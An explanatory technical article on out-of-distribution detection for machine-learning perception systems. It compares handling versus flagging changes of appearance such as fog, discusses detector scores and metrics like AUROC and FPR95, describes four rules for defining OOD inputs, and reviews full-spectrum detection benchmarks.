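# When a perception system should flag weather, lighting and sensor changes, and when it should handle them

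## Changes of appearance and changes of content in perception inputs

A perception system converts signals from cameras, lidars and other sensors into a description of the surroundings that a machine can act on, such as where the road runs and which shapes are vehicles or people. It usually does this with a neural network trained on labelled images, which never cover everything the machine will meet. Suppose a developer trains a car's camera network only on images taken on clear days, with the labels "pedestrian", "car" and "cyclist". The car might later meet a pedestrian in fog, or a kangaroo in the road on a clear day.

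The pedestrian in fog still has a correct label on the network's list, and the network may well output it. Engineers can improve the odds by adding foggy images to the training set, cleaning up the picture before the network processes it, or fitting a second sensor. These measures are meant to help the system *handle* the fog, which means continuing to give a sufficiently correct output. The alternative is to *flag* the fog, which means signalling at run time that nobody should rely on the input or the resulting output. The system can only flag the kangaroo, because every label on the list is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training classes include no dogs. It adds that the system's reaction should not depend on getting a better estimate of the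 label later.

Few researchers dispute that a system should flag new content, such as the kangaroo, but they disagree about changes of appearance, such as the pedestrian in fog. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), most work in the field expects a model to handle a changed appearance and reject only new content. A smaller group argues that a system should also detect and reject inputs with a changed appearance, because the change usually lowers accuracy a good deal.

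### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The joint distribution of images x and their correct labels y factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each kind of image appears and p(y|x) is how probable each label is given the image. If p describes the training data and p′ the conditions of use, *covariate shift* means that p′(x) differs from p(x) while p′(y|x) equals p(y|x). Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues use this definition in their 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, and Amos Storkey illustrates it with smoking in the opening chapter. A ban on smoking in public places changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits.

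The term "covariate shift" comes from statistics, where a covariate is an input variable used to predict an outcome. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments in which the observed covariates follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. The remedy was to weight each observation by the ratio p′(x)/p(x), so that cases common in the population but rare in the sample count for more. With large samples, this weighting is best when the statistical model is too simple to express the true relation between x and y, but the ordinary unweighted fit is best when the model is correct. Covariate shift in this original sense does not change the correct answer for a given input. The harm comes from using a model that approximates p(y|x) well where training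 data were plentiful and badly elsewhere, which fairly describes a network trained on clear days and used in light fog.

*Semantic shift* is the appearance of content, usually a class of object, for which the model has no label. Yang and colleagues write it as a change in p(y). For example, the probability of "kangaroo" was zero in training but is above zero on the road. This also changes p(x), because kangaroos do not look like anything in the training set. Fog and kangaroos both produce unusual images, so a measure of how unusual an image is cannot by itself distinguish a foggy scene, which the network might still label correctly, from a kangaroo, which it cannot.

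Papers define semantic shift differently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in the label probabilities given the image while the distribution of images, p(x), stays the same. A kangaroo in the image hardly meets that condition. Ferreira and colleagues reserve the term for known classes with odd attributes or in odd situations, such as an overturned truck or pedestrians in winter clothes after training in summer, and use "novelty" for the dog.

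### Where the definition of covariate shift fails

Vision researchers also use the term "covariate shift" loosely. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, apply it to blur and compression artefacts. Yang and colleagues count changes of style among their examples, and Ferreira and colleagues include snow, night and defective pixels. In all these cases, the appearance changes but the objects stay the same. Few researchers check whether p(y|x) has also stayed the same.

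A change of lighting or camera is often not covariate shift in the strict sense, because it can change the relation between pixels and label. Storkey treats such changes separately, as *domain shift*. An underlying scene x₀ determines the label, and the sensor records only a transformed version, x = F(x₀). If the light fades or the manufacturer swaps the camera, F changes. The relation between scene and label stays the same, but the relation between pixels and label does not. For example, a mid-grey patch that came from a grey car at noon may come from a white one at dusk. The effect is usually small when the labels are object classes rather than colours. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) concedes that the covariate shift assumption is less clear on real images, but argues that it should still hold approximately for the changes studied there, black borders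 and crops, because these rarely alter the true label. Calling mild changes of appearance covariate shift is defensible for the same reason, since a person would still give the altered picture the same label.

That defence fails in dense fog, where a change of appearance can remove the information needed to label the image. In clear-day training images, a patch of plain grey pixels is nearly always asphalt, sky or a wall, so the probability of "pedestrian" given those pixels is close to zero. In thick fog, there may be a person behind the same grey patch. By Bayes' theorem, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y). Once the fog is so thick that every class produces the same grey, p(x|y) no longer depends on y, and p(y|x) equals p(y), the base rate of each class on that road. The image then holds no information about the object for a model to learn from, however much it is trained.

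This limit is not rare in practice. *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, uses the term "invalid regions" for parts of an image whose content nobody can make out. These generally sit beside valid regions in the same frame. To label them reliably, the annotators consulted the original videos and photographs of the same places in normal conditions. A car has the earlier frames of its own video, but no clear-weather picture of whoever is standing there now. A single foggy frame may therefore contain enough information for a network to label the near half of the street correctly, but not the far half.

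The amount of fog needed to make an object unidentifiable also depends on the object. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) notes that the assumption that labels stay unchanged fails for perturbations without an upper limit, such as Gaussian noise. The assumption becomes unrealistic even for very small perturbations if images can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. A little haze can make it impossible to tell whether a distant figure is a pedestrian or a cyclist, while a bus ten metres away is still identifiable in weather that would stop most drivers.

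### Scores, thresholds and how researchers grade them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector decides which inputs the system should reject. Inputs the model is meant to process are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. Nearly all detectors use a score and a threshold, which *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes as T(x) and γ. If T(x) is at or below γ, the system rejects the input. Otherwise it passes on the network's output.

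The simplest score in wide use is the *maximum softmax probability*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The score is the largest of these numbers. The table shows the calculation for the three-class network, with invented logits and a threshold of 0.70.

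| Input | Logits (pedestrian, car, cyclist) | Largest softmax probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clear day | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | accepted as "pedestrian", correct |
| Pedestrian in fog | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | rejected, though "pedestrian" was correct |
| Kangaroo, clear day | 4, 2.5, 1 | 0.79 | accepted as "pedestrian", wrong |

No threshold lets this detector accept the foggy pedestrian and reject the kangaroo, because it gives the kangaroo the higher score. At 0.50 it accepts both of these difficult images, and at 0.80 it rejects both.

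Real networks do produce such scores. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. That number is worthless as a measure of confidence, but the score was still somewhat useful for ranking inputs, because real digits tended to score even higher. The score also helped to find mistakes on ordinary test images, where nothing had shifted. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguish the problem of predicting whether the classifier is wrong from that of predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution. The two problems can have different answers for a pedestrian in fog.

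Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to grade a ranking without fixing a threshold. They treat one class of inputs, say ID, as positive. For every threshold, the curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positives that the detector classes as positive) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that it wrongly classes as positive). The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC was 90% for the noise images and 95% for photographs of scenes set against a ten-class object dataset. Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

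The AUROC also stays the same however rare the negatives are. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, regard this as an advantage, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. For a vehicle, the warning matters more than the advantage. If ten of 100,000 images show a kangaroo, a detector that catches 95% of the kangaroos and wrongly flags 5% of the other images looks excellent on paper, but only nine or ten of its roughly 5,000 alarms are for a kangaroo.

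A second common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike the AUROC, it changes meaning depending on which class is positive. If ID is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD is the positive class, it is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD inputs. Zhu and colleagues use the first definition, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Becktor and colleagues found both definitions in papers that cite one another but don't explicitly mention the switch.

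The two numbers can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 accepts 95 of 100 ID images and 20 of 100 OOD images, so FPR95 on the first reading is 20%. To reject 95 of the OOD images, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.9, which also rejects 60 of the ID images, so FPR95 on the second reading is 60%. Even at the lower threshold, the detector rejects one ID image in twenty. For a camera that delivers ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average, even when every image is ID.

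### The two costs

Every threshold involves a trade-off between two errors. The system can accept an input that the model gets wrong, as with the kangaroo, which can kill someone. It can also reject an input that the model would have got right, as with the foggy pedestrian in the table. Such rejections reduce availability, the share of the time for which the system delivers its function. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency brake that stops the car for every object a laser senses, and judge it too conservative for this reason. Lost availability matters more if fog belongs to the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work.

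Let r be the probability that the model's output on a given input is correct, A the loss from accepting a wrong output and R the loss from rejecting a right one, and assume the other two outcomes cause no loss. The average loss is then (1 − r)A for accepting and rR for rejecting, so the system should accept when r exceeds A/(A + R). If accepting a wrong output is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right one, r has to exceed 0.99. For the kangaroo r is zero, so the system should reject the output whatever the values of A and R. For the pedestrian in fog r may lie anywhere from the base rate to nearly 1, depending on the fog and the network. Nobody can observe r at run time, so the system has to use a detector's score instead. The raw softmax probability can be a poor substitute, as the digit classifier's 91% on noise shows.

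The usual tests do not directly measure these consequences either. Zhu and colleagues point out that testers normally count every image from the model's validation set as ID, including those it misclassifies, and take OOD images from new classes. A detector therefore scores lower if it rejects a misclassified validation image. Only tests of full-spectrum detection, which add known classes with a changed appearance, include fog. Counting misclassified images as ID can greatly affect published rankings. When Zhu and colleagues counted all ImageNet validation images as ID, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a later method that scores inputs by the network's gradients. When they counted only correctly classified images as ID, the maximum softmax probability was 16.55% better.

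## Choosing which inputs count as out-of-distribution

Evaluating a detector requires first deciding which inputs it should reject. Yang and colleagues give a definition broad enough to cover most of the answers in use, which is that a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whether a model can generalize is a factual question that developers can test, while "does not want to" refers to a choice made by the people who deploy it.

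They can make that choice by one of four rules:

- Under the *class rule*, an input is OOD only if it shows content that is missing from the model's list of labels.
- Under the *training-data rule*, an input is OOD if it departs markedly from the training images in any respect.
- Under the *correctness rule*, an input is OOD if the deployed model gets it wrong.
- Under the *operating-conditions rule*, an input is OOD if it comes from outside the conditions for which the developer designed the system.

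The kangaroo on a clear day is out-of-distribution under the class, training-data and correctness rules. The pedestrian in fog is in-distribution under the class rule but out-of-distribution under the training-data rule. Its status under the correctness rule depends on what the network outputs, and its status under the operating-conditions rule depends on whether the developer's conditions include fog.

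An experiment with brightened photographs shows how much the rules can differ. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raised the brightness of test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network at each step. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. A brightness factor of 1 means the images are unaltered.

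| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Right, per 1,000 images | Wrong, per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.937 | 937 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 804 | 196 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 552 | 448 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 379 | 621 |

Only the light changes between rows. Even at factor 4, the network does much better than guessing, which would get about 100 in 1,000 right.

### The class rule

In the late 2010s, researchers usually tested a detector by training a classifier on one dataset and treating a second dataset as OOD. For example, they might train the classifier on CIFAR-10 objects and use photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) objected that two datasets differ in how people collected and processed the images as well as in what the images show. A detector can therefore score well by responding to differences in collection or processing, and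 they report that very trivial baselines did reasonably well on the existing tests. One common test paired CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet, which also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds. A detector was marked correct for rejecting a Tiny ImageNet dog, even though "dog" was one of the classifier's classes.

Ahmed and Courville start instead from what a user needs, which is a system that keeps working with a new camera or a different image compression but flags a new kind of object. In their examples, the serious mistake is to assign something new to a known category. If a naturalist uploads a picture of an undescribed species, the software should refer it to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should flag a disease that isn't among its categories. They recommend holding out one class at a time, training the classifier on the remaining classes, and checking whether the detector flags images of the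 missing one. Known and unknown images then come from the same source, so incidental differences between datasets help the detector much less.

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu and colleagues (2020) separated the two kinds of shift experimentally. They used DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in several styles, including photographs and sketches, and split the classes into groups A and B. With photographs of group A as the training data, sketches of group A differ only in style, photographs of group B differ only in content, and sketches of group B differ in both. The change of content alone was the hardest to detect, and the double change was the easiest. The detectors therefore reacted more readily to a change of style, which they should ignore under the class rule, than to a change of content. Later authors built the class rule on this distinction between style and content, but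 Hsu and colleagues counted all three sets as OOD.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes the general argument for the rule and proposes a benchmark based on it. It argues that treating a change of contrast, lighting or viewpoint as a sign of OOD contradicts the primary goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training distribution. For example, if a car's detector rejected all foggy inputs, improving the network's performance in fog would not change how the car behaved.

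Applying the rule takes judgement because what counts as content depends on the task, so the same image can be ID for one network and OOD for another. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The image is an anomaly for a network that classifies scenes, but the odd surroundings should not make an object-recognition network less certain that the bed is a bed. In a car, snow on the road is a change of appearance for the network that finds pedestrians, but it may be new content for a network that classifies road surfaces.

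Under the class rule, all four versions of the brightened images are in-distribution, including the 621 in 1,000 that the network gets wrong at factor 4. An image becomes out-of-distribution only when it no longer shows the object. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the brightest picture of a dog in their series is still a dog, and nobody can answer that from the list of labels.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) object to expecting a model to generalize when a change to a medical image hides, distorts or removes the visual cues needed for a decision, as thick fog can in a street scene. The task is then ill-posed, meaning that the input no longer determines an answer, and they would rather have the system discard the prediction.

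Their own measurements come from photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on about 25,000 images without pen marks, then tested them on images with pen marks on the skin. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink. This does not quite establish that the task had become ill-posed, because a dermatologist could presumably still judge a lesion with a pen mark beside it. The inked images may also show harder cases than the clean ones. Still, accuracy can drop sharply when the appearance of the images changes and the classes stay the same, and a detector that rejected the inked images would lose points on a benchmark built on the class rule.

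A defender of the class rule can reply that the developer should add inked images to the training set. Anthony and colleagues answer that privacy and the difficulty of acquiring images often make it impractical to cover every artefact in medicine. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard it is to get the data. The case for insisting on generalization is strong where a developer can easily collect or simulate the missing conditions, as with moderate changes of brightness. It is weaker where the developer can't predict the next artefact, and it fails where the image has lost the information the system needs.

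### The training-data rule

A developer who has tested a network only on images like the training images has no evidence about how it performs on others. Under the training-data rule, this lack of evidence is reason enough to reject those other images. Yang and colleagues consider the rule reasonable for high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images, where people expect a model to be very conservative and to predict only on inputs from the training distribution. They also consider it reasonable for privacy-sensitive uses and for game-playing programs whose designers never meant them to work in another environment.

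The rule is also convenient because the tester can call an unusual image OOD without knowing its correct label or anything about the classifier. If the classifier is replaced but the training data stay the same, the same images remain OOD.

The word "markedly" is hard to apply because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, nobody can say where in the brightness series the images stop belonging to the training distribution. At factor 2, accuracy has fallen by 13 points, but the network still gets more than 80% of the images right. If the developer draws the line just above factor 1, the system throws away 804 right outputs at factor 2 to stop 196 wrong ones. Reading the rule strictly doesn't solve this. Guérin and colleagues cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), who showed that new images almost never lie in the convex hull of the training images, the region that contains every weighted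 average of them. Ordinary test images lie outside it too, so on a strict reading only the training images themselves are clearly ID.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares deciding which inputs count as out-of-distribution to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. It grades test images by their degree of semantic and covariate shift and reports a detector's performance at each level. These results describe a detector better than a single score does, but an operator still has to choose the level at which the system should reject an input.

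The rule also depends on a measure of distance from the training data, and the common measures can behave oddly. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors and found that the more a small artefact resembles something in the training images, the more easily a detector usually finds it. Much of their analysis uses the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from typical training features and gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. With this score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like the reddish lesions in the images.

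A second experiment, with chest X-rays, makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to the ink images. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to detect enlarged hearts, which show up as bright regions, and pasted a square covering 1% of the area into the test images. The AUROC fell by 6.31% on average as the square went from very bright to very dark. They then trained new networks on images in which the hearts had been darkened. This time dark squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.28% as the square went from dark to bright. The squares and the scoring method were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned to look for.

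The likely cause is that scores such as Mahalanobis discount changes in directions where the network's features already vary a lot. If the features vary greatly with colour, even a large change of colour adds little to the score. For detectors that use hidden features, AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower on artefacts that did not resemble the lesion than on those that did, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors that use the network's confidence. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several methods. The size of the effect depends on the settings. Anthony and colleagues report the settings that worked best on each kind of artefact, which a developer could not choose without having seen the artefact. With features from some other layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

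In the ink images, how easily a colour was detected as unusual was only weakly related to how much it reduced accuracy. The correlation between each colour's loss of accuracy and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data, was 0.39. This figure is rough because the comparison covers four colours and only 22 images each show red or green ink alone, but it doesn't support using distance from the training data as a stand-in for error.

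### The correctness rule

Guérin and colleagues propose to drop the stand-in and define the target by the errors themselves. Let f be the deployed network and Ω(x) the correct answer for input x. The *scope* of the model is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An input is *out-of-model-scope* (OMS) if the network gets it wrong, and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Which inputs are OMS depends on the network, because a second network trained for the same task will usually be right on a somewhat different set.

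Flagging the inputs a network gets wrong is a different target from the usual OOD labels. Those labels include inputs that look unlike the training data but that the network gets right, and they leave out the network's errors on inputs that resemble the training data. Making a detector better at recognising OOD inputs can't correct either mismatch.

To see how much this choice matters, Guérin and colleagues worked out what a perfect OOD detector would achieve. They used three image datasets as ID: CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the ID test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered on purpose to make the network fail. They ran all 27 pairings through two types of network, a DenseNet and a ResNet.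 They could simulate the perfect detector because they knew which set every image came from.

They then measured how well the perfect detector found the network's errors. Recall is the share of errors it rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are errors. In the 18 experiments with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Recall was lower still for changes of appearance and attacks. Precision was always 1 for new classes, because the network cannot classify them correctly, but it dropped considerably for the other sets.

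The brightness series shows where these losses come from. The network makes 63 errors on 1,000 unaltered images and 448 on the same images at brightness factor 3, for a total of 511. A perfect OOD detector accepts every unaltered image and rejects every brightened one. It therefore catches 448 of the 511 errors, a recall of 0.88, but it also rejects 552 correct outputs, so its precision is 0.45.

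Recall also depends on the mixture of images, so the figure of 0.93 is weak evidence of recall on a road, where new content is much rarer than in these tests. In the earlier case of ten kangaroo images in 100,000, if the network misclassifies 5% of the rest, a perfect detector of new classes catches ten errors, which may be among the most dangerous, and misses about 5,000.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two work on the network's features: the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects whatever falls outside them. The other four use the maximum softmax probability or a related score called energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. Across the 54 combinations of OOD set and network, the monitors compared differently when scored on catching the network's errors than when scored on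 finding OOD images. Outside-the-Box, for instance, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not clearly find the largest share of OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

The rule also affects how to build a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, so a monitor that uses all 50,000 as examples of safe inputs learns from 127 bad examples. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, the mean recall of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the experiments.

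Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, arrive at the same rule from the dispute over covariate shift. They label a test image +1 if the deployed classifier gets it right and −1 if it does not, whatever kind of shift the image shows. The class rule, which accepts all shifted images of known classes, is then the special case where the classifier is right about all of them. Rejecting every shifted image is the special case where the classifier is always wrong about them and always right about ordinary images. Real classifiers are somewhere in between. For the pedestrian in fog, the system should accept the output of a robust network and reject that of a weak one, so a developer who improves the network can have more of its outputs accepted.

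Averly and Chao tested a range of classifiers and detectors with ImageNet as the ID dataset. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the ID images that the classifier got right, and reported results separately for misclassified ID images, misclassified shifted images and images of new classes. No method was best at detecting all three. The plain maximum softmax probability did well on both kinds of misclassified image, often better than more advanced methods. They also found that the more robust a classifier is to shifted images, the easier it is to detect the ones it still gets wrong. If that holds for driving images, making a perception system better at handling fog would also make it easier to flag the foggy images it still gets wrong.

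The rule depends on an image's correct label, which is unknown at run time, so it can be used to evaluate a monitor but not as a monitor itself. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) similarly criticizes Averly and Chao for exposing the problems of existing methods without providing a solution. The rule can still be useful for evaluation, and Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) adopt it for that purpose in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, their study of how to set thresholds.

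A more serious difficulty is that retraining can change the labels. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a network with another of the same accuracy, 93.7%. Each makes 63 errors per 1,000 unaltered images, but not necessarily on the same images, so up to 126 labels can switch between "accept" and "reject". The foggy pedestrian's label may change with an update, though the kangaroo's never does. If the manufacturer has kept a labelled test set, it can recompute the labels with just one run of the new network. But two teams with different networks can no longer share one set of ID and OOD labels, and a test report on the monitor applies only to the version of the network that the engineers tested.

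The correctness rule can also count an input as within the model's scope when the model was right only by luck. Anthony and colleagues argue that a right answer by coincidence does not make a prediction trustworthy, and that a system should still flag such cases. For example, in very thick fog, a network might output "road" for every patch of grey. It would be right wherever nobody happened to be standing, so the rule would place nearly all of those patches within the model's scope. Measuring how often the network is right on inputs of that kind, rather than whether it was right this time, could address this. But someone would then have to decide which inputs are of that kind, which means drawing the sort of boundary that the correctness rule seemed to make unnecessary.

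Under the correctness rule, 63, 196, 448 and 621 images per 1,000 are OOD at the four levels in the brightness series. The rule sets no cutoff between brightness factors, so a good monitor has to identify the OOD images individually.

### The operating-conditions rule

Yang and colleagues say that the application should determine what "distribution" means. The operating-conditions rule applies this literally by having the developer list the conditions the system is designed for, such as a minimum visibility, a range of light levels and a particular camera. Every input from outside those conditions is OOD, whatever the network outputs.

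An operator can read such a rule before buying the system. Checking whether the car has left the stated conditions often doesn't require the network in doubt, because a light meter, rain sensor or clock can show it. The limits still apply after the developer retrains the network, although the developer should confirm that the new version still meets them. For any condition the developer has listed, such as fog, an input beyond the limit is OOD even if the network gets it right by luck.

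Measured accuracy can help set the limits. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has set. This definition suits an operating limit because it applies to a set, such as all images at a given brightness, rather than to a single image. If the system knows only an image's brightness, the chance r that the output is right equals the accuracy at that brightness. The earlier condition for accepting the output, r > A/(A + R), can be written as A/R < r/(1 − r). Here A is the loss from accepting a wrong output and R is the loss from rejecting a right one.

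For the four brightness levels, r/(1 − r) is 14.9, 4.1, 1.2 and 0.6. If a developer considers a wrong output three times as bad as losing a right one, the limit should be between factors 2 and 3. If a wrong output is ten times as bad, the limit should be between factors 1 and 2. If it is 99 times as bad, even the unaltered images fail, so no brightness limit is strict enough and the developer needs a better network or a monitor that can detect individual errors.

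The rule misses changes that nobody thought to include in the stated conditions. Anthony and colleagues chose to study ink partly because hospital records do not show it. A check of the data stored with a medical image could catch a new scanner or a different hospital, but only the image shows that someone has drawn on the skin. A car's stated conditions may likewise cover rain and darkness but not mud on the lens. They may also omit new content. If they do not mention animals, the rule cannot determine whether a kangaroo on a clear day is OOD. An input within the stated conditions can still produce an error, as 63 in 1,000 unaltered images do.

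### What each rule requires

The four rules can coexist in one vehicle because they suit different decisions. An operator needs stated conditions to know when the car may drive itself, while an engineer testing the monitor needs to know which outputs were wrong. Confusion starts when someone grades a detector using labels from a rule it wasn't built for, such as counting a fog detector's alarms as mistakes because pedestrians are on the list of known classes. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) also sorts detection problems by application, and reports that dividing shifts into semantic and non-semantic did not help with this.

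| Rule | What someone has to know to apply it | OOD images in the brightness series | Effect of retraining | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | The model's list of labels and the true content of each test image | None, while a person can still name the object | None, unless the list changes | Researchers who compare how well models generalize; users whose main worry is an unknown object, species or disease |
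| Training data | The training images, a measure of distance from them and a cut-off | All images beyond the chosen cut-off | None, unless the training data change | Developers of narrow, high-risk tools who have no evidence about other inputs |
| Correctness | The deployed model's output and the correct answer for each test image | 63, 196, 448 and 621 per 1,000 at factors 1 to 4 | The tester has to recompute every label | Engineers who test a run-time monitor for one particular model |
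| Operating conditions | The written limits and a way to measure whether they hold | All images above the stated brightness limit | None, once the developer has confirmed the limits for the new version | Operators, buyers and regulators who decide where and when the system may run |

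## Labelling a benchmark for full-spectrum detection

To test a detector under the class rule, someone has to collect images of known classes with a changed appearance and check whether the detector accepts them. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier tests either left such images out or counted them as OOD. The paper proposes to score detectors on four groups of test images:

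- *Training ID* images show known classes and come from the same source as the training data.
- *Covariate-shifted ID* (csID) images show known classes with a changed appearance.
- *Near-OOD* images show unknown classes but look similar to the training images.
- *Far-OOD* images show unknown classes and look very different from the training images.

In *full-spectrum OOD detection*, the detector should accept ID and csID inputs and reject near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. For the car network trained on clear days, the pedestrian in fog is csID, the kangaroo is near-OOD, and a photograph of a kitchen would be far-OOD.

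### DIGITS, OBJECTS and COVID

The paper fills these groups with existing datasets to make three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Training ID | csID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST handwritten digits (60,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) | 9,298 digits from USPS and 26,032 photographed house numbers from SVHN | notMNIST (letters) and FashionMNIST (clothes) | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 |
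| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 images |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from one source (2,443 positive and 2,501 negative for COVID-19) | 132 and 243 positive chest X-rays from two other sources | 200 bone X-rays and 544 CT images from COVID datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, textures, Tiny ImageNet |

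In DIGITS, a small network learns to read white handwritten digits on a black background. A photographed house number has colours, shadows and a cluttered background, but it still shows one of the ten digits, so the image is csID. The letters in notMNIST belong to none of the digit classes, although they look much more like the training images than the house numbers do. A detector that rejects whatever looks unusual will therefore reject the house numbers before the letters.

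In COVID, the network learns to tell infected patients from uninfected ones. X-rays from another hospital may differ in contrast, resolution or patient position, but the same two diagnoses apply. They count as csID because a diagnostic system needs to predict reliably on images from other hospitals and machines. A bone X-ray is near-OOD because neither diagnosis would be correct for it.

Two choices limit what the COVID scores mean. All 375 csID images are positive cases, so they can't show whether a detector rejects X-rays of uninfected patients at another hospital. The CT images are also a doubtful choice for near-OOD. A CT scan of an infected lung shows the disease the network learned to name, recorded by a different kind of scanner, so it could be csID on a strict reading of the class rule. Rejecting CT scans makes sense in a system designed only for X-rays, but the reason comes from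 the operating-conditions rule.

### What the new labels did to existing scores

Adding the csID images to DIGITS lowered the mean near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 96.06% to 36.12%. ODIN, a method that rescales the softmax and slightly alters the input, fell from 96.97% to 33.77%. These results date from 2022 and come from LeNet-5, a very small network by current standards, so they are mainly of historical interest. They show how far a score can fall when the tester adds images of known classes from other sources.

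An AUROC of 36% is worse than guessing. The AUROC averages over pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so if the tester pools clean and shifted ID images, and a share w of them is clean, then

AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(clean) + (1 − w) × AUROC(csID)

DIGITS has 10,000 clean and 35,330 shifted ID images, so w is 0.22. Assuming that the same network produced both results, the AUROC for the csID images alone was about 19%. This means that in about four out of five comparisons, the detector gave a letter or a piece of clothing a higher in-distribution score than a digit from another source. The pooled AUROC also depends on the sizes of the datasets, and would have been about 58% with equal numbers of clean and shifted digits.

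The paper also reports results for a score that uses only the averages and standard deviations of the features in the network's first layer. These mostly capture style, such as contrast and background, and carry little information about the object shown. On the old version of DIGITS, this score had a near-OOD AUROC of 99.78%. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on the old test by recognising the style of MNIST, without learning anything about digits. SEM, the paper's proposed detection score, is designed to cancel out this style information.

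### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, built larger full-spectrum benchmarks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on a 200-class subset of it. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses these instead of the 2022 benchmarks, which it describes as limited in scale and unavailable in the official repository.

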